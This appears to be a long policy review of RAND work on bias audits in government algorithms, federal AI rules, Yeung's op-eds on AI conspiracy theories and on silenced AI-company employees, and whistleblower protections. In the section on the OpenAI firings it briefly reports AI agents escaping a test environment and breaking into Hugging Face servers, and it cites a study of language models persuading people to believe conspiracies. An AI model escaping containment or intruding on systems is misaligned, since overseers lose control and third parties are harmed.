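Osoba and Khan, two of the 2021 paper's co-authors, later helped make the case for using algorithms despite these problems. In *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense*, Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues (2023) considered software that might help the military decide whom to promote. They recommended auditing both the performance and the training data of any algorithm that informs high-stakes decisions about people. They didn't think leaving such decisions to humans alone would be better, because it is much easier to audit an algorithm and constrain it to meet a chosen standard than to do the same with a human decision process.

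To help with this, they built a software tool that measures an algorithm's fairness, adjusts it and shows how much accuracy is lost as a result. They demonstrated it only on a hypothetical promotion algorithm, since the Pentagon wasn't yet using machine learning to manage personnel. They also found that the Pentagon's policies on equity were mostly too vague to express mathematically. For example, the Pentagon wants promotion by merit and a force that mirrors the country's demographics, but these goals can conflict when groups differ in their qualifications.

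In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) doubts that fixing algorithms in this way achieves much. Narayanan agrees that bias is easier to measure in a centralized automated system than in scattered human decisions, and cites cases where scrutiny worked, such as Amazon scrapping a gender-biased résumé screener. But Narayanan considers these exceptions, and thinks an algorithm's statistical properties often have little to do with what happens to people.

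Bail decisions provide evidence for both sides. Narayanan describes a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which algorithmic predictions could have improved on human judgment, reducing crime by up to 24.7 percent without more jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. But when Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black ones, because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did.

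An audit of the scores alone would miss this. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black defendants all receive the same low score, and rural judges release 90 percent of defendants with that score while urban judges release 60 percent. If 80 of the white defendants but only 20 of the Black defendants are in rural counties, judges release 84 white and 66 Black defendants. That is a gap of 18 people, even though the scores are identical and no judge treats anyone differently by race. In principle, the fifth step in the 2021 paper could catch this gap if the agency tracks what officials do with the output as well as the output itself.

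Narayanan also objects that bias audits can distract from whether a product works. A tool that picked people at random would easily pass a racial bias audit. Vendors of hiring software advertise that they have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders test whether its scores predict job performance. In one independent test, a video interview tool called Retorio gave the same candidate much higher scores after journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. The Stanford researchers got unusually good access to a vendor's recommendations, but their reported results concern disparities and shared rejections, so they don't answer this objection.

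Narayanan worries most about the lack of explanations and appeals for people who have been wrongly judged. Dutch officials used an automated system in the 2010s to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. According to Narayanan, such systems have often relied on flawed data and given the accused no chance to appeal. Companies resist appeals because handling them requires human staff, and saving on staff is a major reason to automate. The main measures in the 2021 paper check the system as a whole and wouldn't by themselves give a wrongly flagged person somewhere to complain. Yeung's 2020 report on face recognition, however, did treat the lack of accessible redress as a warning sign.

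Narayanan's argument is stronger against treating a passed audit as proof of fairness than against auditing itself. An appeal corrects one person's case and may never reveal that the same error affects thousands of others, so an agency would do well to have both audits and appeals.

Even a sound audit leaves open what to do about its findings. The people Ziosi and Pruss interviewed drew very different conclusions from the same evidence of bias in Chicago. Some researchers and police officers saw an allocation problem that better distributed patrols could solve. One officer denied any bias, saying "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be." Several members of community organizations blamed structural racism. One opposed any use of the tool, while others wanted investment in their neighborhoods rather than more policing.

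Interviews with 18 people can't show how common each view is in Chicago, especially since 44 of the 62 people approached did not take part. But they show a difficulty for the 2021 paper's proposal that DHS set standards for measuring bias. A standard could settle how large a gap in arrests is, but the officer and the organizers disagree about what causes the gap and whether more police would help. That disagreement should be addressed in the planning step, before anyone chooses a measure.

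### US rules for government AI in 2026

The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI led to special requirements for federal systems that could affect people's rights or safety. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Brookings reports that later memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget kept much of the structure, including chief AI officers in agencies and public lists of AI uses. The memoranda replaced the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories with a single "high-impact" category.

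The definition also became narrower. Under Biden, agencies had to report risk details for systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, but under Trump they have to do so only for systems whose output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. This could matter a great deal for decision aids, the subject of the 2021 paper. An investigator may consider a risk score alongside many other facts, so the score can influence a decision without being its principal basis.

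So far, the change has had a modest effect on the lists. Brookings matched more than 1,000 systems across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their special status. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and some of the 32 help FBI field offices sort threats. Agencies said they downgraded more than half of the 32 because the systems weren't the principal basis for a decision. The total still grew, from 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses in 2024 to 445 high-impact ones in 2025, as agencies reported far more AI overall.

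Compliance looks like a bigger problem than the definition. Agencies are supposed to report on testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for each high-impact system. These requirements cover much of what the 2021 paper recommended and add appeals. Yet agencies left out some of the required information for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use in 2025. An agency may have tested a system without reporting the test, but outsiders have no way to tell.

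These federal rules don't govern purchases by city police departments or state courts, which can use voluntary guidance instead. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a RAND report, sorts AI tools by the functions and decisions they support in policing, courts, prisons and community supervision. The Council on Criminal Justice commissioned the report partly because officials lack a shared understanding of where such tools are used and how their risks differ.

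The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* gives advice closer to the 2021 paper's. It advises agencies to secure termination rights before acquiring a system, regularly assess its effects on different demographic groups, and train users about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. It also recommends a formal reassessment at least once a year and raises the question of whether the system demonstrably outperforms the alternatives, which Narayanan thinks bias audits have let vendors avoid.

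## The 2023 and 2024 op-eds on public distrust and dissent inside AI companies

Audits may reassure people who trust the auditors, but probably not people who think AI's makers are conspiring against them. In *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming*, a USA Today op-ed that RAND republished in June 2023, Yeung called AI "a technology ready-made for conspiratorial thinking" and proposed ways to counter such beliefs. In a second op-ed a year later, he accused AI companies of silencing employees who warned of danger. This gives the public some good reasons for the suspicion he had tried to reduce in the first op-ed.

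### Why AI might attract conspiracy theories

Yeung argues that AI systems can't explain their own predictions, which leaves room for people to invent explanations. Chatbots also turn a lot of information into simple, fluent answers that sound human, so people tend to believe them. Conspiracy theories have a similar appeal because they fit scattered facts into a neat story and spare people from thinking critically. They also need conspirators. AI comes mostly from large technology companies, whose customers include the military, the tax authorities and the police, and many people already distrust these institutions.

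The point about institutions is the most convincing. Fluency explains why people might believe a chatbot too readily, which is almost the opposite of suspecting it. Yeung conflates two problems by blaming the explanation gap on AI's reliance on correlation. A table that adds two points to a defendant's score for each earlier arrest also relies on correlation, but anyone can see how it works. The developer of COMPAS chose to keep its workings secret, and a company can end that kind of secrecy whenever it likes. A large neural network is much harder to explain, even for the people who built it.

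Yeung worries that conspiracy theories could put people off useful applications of AI or lead to violence against those who deploy it. The false claim that 5G spread COVID-19, for example, led to attacks on cell towers in the United Kingdom. Rival states or companies could also deliberately spread theories about AI, tailored to what a particular group finds most threatening.

Yeung proposes a messaging campaign that starts before conspiracy theories take hold. It would warn people when they encounter misinformation, retract false claims repeatedly and try to calm the emotions that the theories stir up. It would stress broad scientific and public agreement to reach people with different political views. It would also explain particular uses of AI, such as face recognition in stadiums, including who collects the data, what they collect and why.

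Yeung also suggests telling people that algorithms are "a mere reflection of ourselves, surfacing what we desire to see." This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 op-ed, in which companies and hostile states slant algorithms for their own ends. It also leaves out the choices that developers and buyers make, which the 2021 paper examined step by step. If a campaign used this line, conspiracy theorists could correctly point out that it was false.

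### Would the messages work?

Yeung says people are more likely to accept scientific knowledge when they know that scientists agree on it, but this only helps where scientists do agree. They agree that 5G doesn't spread viruses, but not on how dangerous AI is. Yeung opens his 2024 op-ed by saying that many top technologists think AI could either save us or kill us. In the opinion piece *Will AI lead us to extinction* (2026), Ara, a Georgetown computer scientist, complains that the heads of AI companies are often the first to point out the grave dangers of their own products. A campaign could truthfully report agreement on narrow facts, such as what a stadium's cameras record, but not on whether AI as a whole is safe.

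Some of the best evidence on changing conspiracy beliefs comes from conversations rather than campaigns. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 American conspiracy believers talk to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. *Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the procedure. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their evidence for it. The AI summarized the theory, and participants rated their belief in the summary. The AI then answered their evidence over several turns.

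Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect remained two months later. It appeared even among people with entrenched beliefs and extended to conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered. But a 20 percent fall would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, leaving them less sure but still a believer.

Costello and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts at correction may have failed because the counterevidence wasn't compelling enough or tailored to the individual. This is a problem for Yeung's plan because a public campaign mostly gives everyone the same message. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) supports this worry. Its two experiments, with 472 and 1,042 participants, took place within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk.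 People who discussed the conspiracy theories with an AI had weaker conspiracy beliefs afterward than people who discussed something irrelevant with an AI or read a static fact sheet. The fact sheet, the closest thing here to one of Yeung's messages, may still have done some good.

The same experiments partly support Yeung's advice to act early. They show that people can still change their minds in the first days after an event. But the participants already held conspiratorial views, so the experiments didn't test warnings given beforehand, which Yeung wanted most. Only some analyses found weaker belief in other conspiracy theories one or two months later.

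Later work has extended the method to older and more hateful beliefs. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report success with beliefs that have been central to anti-Jewish prejudice for centuries.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that AI could also persuade people that a conspiracy theory was true. Researchers recruited people who were unsure about a theory and randomly assigned them to an AI that argued either for it or against it. Afterwards, the researchers had the AI correct its false claims in a second conversation, which a propagandist would not do. Yeung's fear of tailored conspiracy theories therefore looks better founded than it did in 2023.

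None of these experiments set out to test theories about AI itself. Nieman Lab reports that the conversations in the 2024 study worked even for people who strongly distrust AI. But someone who suspects OpenAI of hiding dangers has a sensible reason to discount an OpenAI model's assurance that the company isn't hiding any, even if the model is accurate on other topics, such as the moon landing.

### Who has to earn trust

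The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had raised a more basic objection to this kind of project around 2021, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a draft proposal on managing bias in AI. The ACLU complained that the draft treated managing bias as a way to build public trust, which put the burden on the public to trust more when institutions should first have to prove themselves trustworthy. Courts, police and banks were already using AI with well-documented bias, and the ACLU thought they had a poor record of responding to public criticism.

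The ACLU wanted neutral third parties to audit AI systems regularly and the results to be made public. It also wanted appeals and compensation for people whom AI tools had misjudged. It wanted developers to consult the people a system would affect, such as those in pretrial detention, and not just "experts" and "end users". It asked NIST to say when an agency should drop an AI system or never build it.

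Yeung's 2023 op-ed answers part of this objection. Yeung says researchers and developers should try to ensure that AI tools don't cause undue harm "and then make it clear to the rest of us what they are doing." The ACLU also wants better conduct to come before reassurance. Telling people what data a system collects, and why, also treats their questions as reasonable.

But Yeung leaves the checking of AI tools to the people who build them. A stadium could fully follow the advice by announcing that it scans every visitor's face to look for banned fans and that a named contractor runs the system. Visitors would still not know how often the system mistakes an innocent person for a banned one, or whether it does so more often for people with darker skin. An independent audit could measure both. Yeung also treats slower adoption as a harm caused by conspiracy beliefs, whereas the ACLU thinks that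 refusing a system is sometimes the right decision.

### The 2024 op-ed on silenced employees

In *AI companies say safety is a priority. It's not*, published in the San Francisco Chronicle and reposted in full under the Spanish title *Inteligencia artificial y seguridad*, Yeung turned to the companies' internal culture. OpenAI wanted employees to be "perfectly aligned" with its mission, which Yeung thought would produce groupthink, in which members of a close group value agreement so much that they stop examining their decisions properly. Such groups can become secretive, distrust outsiders and punish members who object.

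Yeung's main historical example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had warned about its rocket boosters in freezing weather, but their leaders overruled them, perhaps because the leaders felt pressure not to delay the launch. Yeung also describes a Microsoft engineer who worried that the company's AI tools were producing violent and sexual images. The engineer asked Microsoft to withdraw the tools, then went public, and said the company's lawyers demanded the deletion of a LinkedIn post. Frances Haugen, who revealed Facebook's internal research on how Instagram harmed teenage girls, said that person after person had tackled the problem inside the company and worn themselves out.

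In all of these cases, people spoke up and their managers didn't act. Groupthink may explain some of that, but so may deadlines and profits, which Yeung also mentions. An anonymous hotline helps an employee who is afraid to speak, but it would have done little for the Challenger engineers, who had already warned their leaders and needed someone with the authority to stop the launch.

Yeung's first suggestion is that AI companies could ban nondisparagement or confidentiality clauses. Yeung credits the idea to an open letter from AI company insiders and notes that OpenAI said it had already acted. But companies have much better reasons for confidentiality clauses, which forbid sharing their secrets, than for nondisparagement clauses, which forbid criticizing them.

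Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, faced both. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, published by AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement containing a nondisparagement clause. The refusal put at risk company shares that news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 percent of the Kokotajlo family's wealth. Kokotajlo kept the right to criticize OpenAI but remained bound by a confidentiality agreement signed on joining.

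Kokotajlo then helped organize the open letter. AIWI counted 13 signatories from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while Yeung put the number at nine in the op-ed. The letter was more careful about secrets than Yeung's summary of it. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, to set up anonymous reporting, to support open criticism, and not to punish employees who share confidential information about risks. The last request would protect an employee who reveals a failed safety test, but not one who sells the company's code.

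Yeung also wants companies to encourage constructive dissent, meaning disagreement that may reveal errors. They could expand "bug bounty" programs, which pay employees and customers for finding flaws in software, or appoint a devil's advocate to oppose whatever a team agrees on. A devil's advocate can raise an objection that nobody else dares to, but colleagues may dismiss it because objecting is that person's job.

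Bug bounties work better for problems that one person can demonstrate. If a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions, a customer can send the company the exact question that produced them. But a job applicant can't use a single rejection to show that a hiring tool disfavors Black applicants, because the pattern only appears across many people, and usually only the vendor or the employer has the records. A reward for reporting bias would therefore need to come with access to data. For catastrophic risks, another RAND report, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), recommends well-structured disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers who look for problems.

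The military example is weaker. Yeung says special operations forces value cohesion but still encourage dissent from any rank, and cites Army doctrine on having small teams and individuals act autonomously. Soldiers who can act on their own aren't necessarily free to tell a commander that the plan is bad.

### Whistleblower protection since 2024

OpenAI removed nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements in May 2024 and promised to release former employees from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual. More than 500 people may have signed such agreements, but AIWI knows of only five who have publicly confirmed their release. Anthropic also dropped the clauses and said it wouldn't enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

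In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written in late 2025, found that the policy offered few specific guarantees. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. Most employees also work at will, so OpenAI can dismiss them without giving a reason, and they could lose valuable future payouts.

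As of January 2026, AIWI counted OpenAI as the only major AI company to have published its full policy, although Anthropic had promised to do the same. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, scored companies on whether they say that nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements can't block safety-related whistleblowing. AIWI reports that Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

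These policies are promises that a company can change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that, according to the same institute, the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. Laws are harder to reverse, and in September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced AI to be more open about safety and strengthens whistleblower protections for their staff. But Transformer notes that SB 53 defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047, a bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier, and sets a higher bar for which disclosures are protected. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further by making restrictive nondisclosure agreements unenforceable and letting whistleblowers who suffer retaliation sue in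 federal court for double back pay.

Executives reasonably worry that stronger protection for dissenting employees could make a company hard to manage, or let employees leak trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell a leak from a warning.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but didn't describe what the three had done.

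The researchers give a different account. Korbak reports being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a July incident. In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers say in their letter that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing materials. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also warn that communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement at the company.

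Both accounts could be partly true, since employees can break a rule on sensitive information while trying to report a danger. Without the messages and the rules, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified. A ban on nondisparagement clauses would not have protected the three, because OpenAI's stated reason for firing them was confidentiality. The case supports Yeung's broader point that removing explicit threats isn't enough, because even if OpenAI was right to fire them, colleagues who don't know what the rules allow may decide to say less.

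### Outside auditors for AI companies

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also agreed to let outsiders check their work, in a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company is supposed to have four layers of checks: controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The last layer addresses the weakness in the Challenger case, because the auditors would report to people with the power to act.

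The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by January 31, 2027. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the pledges remain voluntary.

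Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the need for public confidence when presenting the checks at the White House, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But the terms Mascellino describes don't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings, a requirement the ACLU wanted for audits of bias. The risks named in the accord concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems, so an auditor could complete the audit without checking whether a model treats some groups unfairly.

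### Can disclosure reconcile the two op-eds?

The two op-eds are compatible in principle, because someone can reject false theories about AI and still believe that its makers hide things. But it can be hard to tell which suspicions are false. In 2023, a claim that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements they weren't allowed to mention would have sounded like a conspiracy theory, and a campaign following Yeung's advice could have dismissed it in good faith. The claim was true, but the practice became public only after Kokotajlo refused to sign.

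Yeung recommends disclosure in both op-eds, and that shared recommendation is the most promising way to reconcile them. In 2023 Yeung wanted the public to know how organizations use AI, and in 2024 suggested that companies explain their safety processes more clearly and respond publicly to criticism. Disclosure can correct false beliefs and confirm true ones, while a message designed only to reassure encourages trust whatever the facts are.

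However, a disclosure is informative only if it is harder to make for a company with something to hide. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have serious safety problems. If all 100 publish a statement saying they take safety seriously, readers should still put the chance that any one of them has serious problems at 50 percent. Now suppose an auditor passes 45 of the 50 sound companies and wrongly passes 15 of the 50 with serious problems. Of the 60 companies that pass, 15 have serious problems, so a published pass lowers the chance to 25 percent. If the companies announce only that they have hired an auditor, the chance is still 50 percent.

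Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the September accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Optimism from companies that police themselves resembles the 50 percent case, and Yeung's 2023 campaign would have the same weakness if it relied on what developers chose to say.

A company's statements are more believable when its employees are free to contradict false ones. The 2024 proposals could therefore help the 2023 campaign, though Yeung doesn't draw this connection. A company that wants the public to believe its account of its safety work has a reason to protect the employees who could dispute it.

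A committed conspiracy theorist can dismiss an audit as part of the plot. Companies also have to keep some security details secret, but they could publish a good deal without revealing them. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wants companies to report how often employees use internal whistleblowing channels and what happened to their complaints. As of late 2025, OpenAI had not committed to doing so, according to Transformer.
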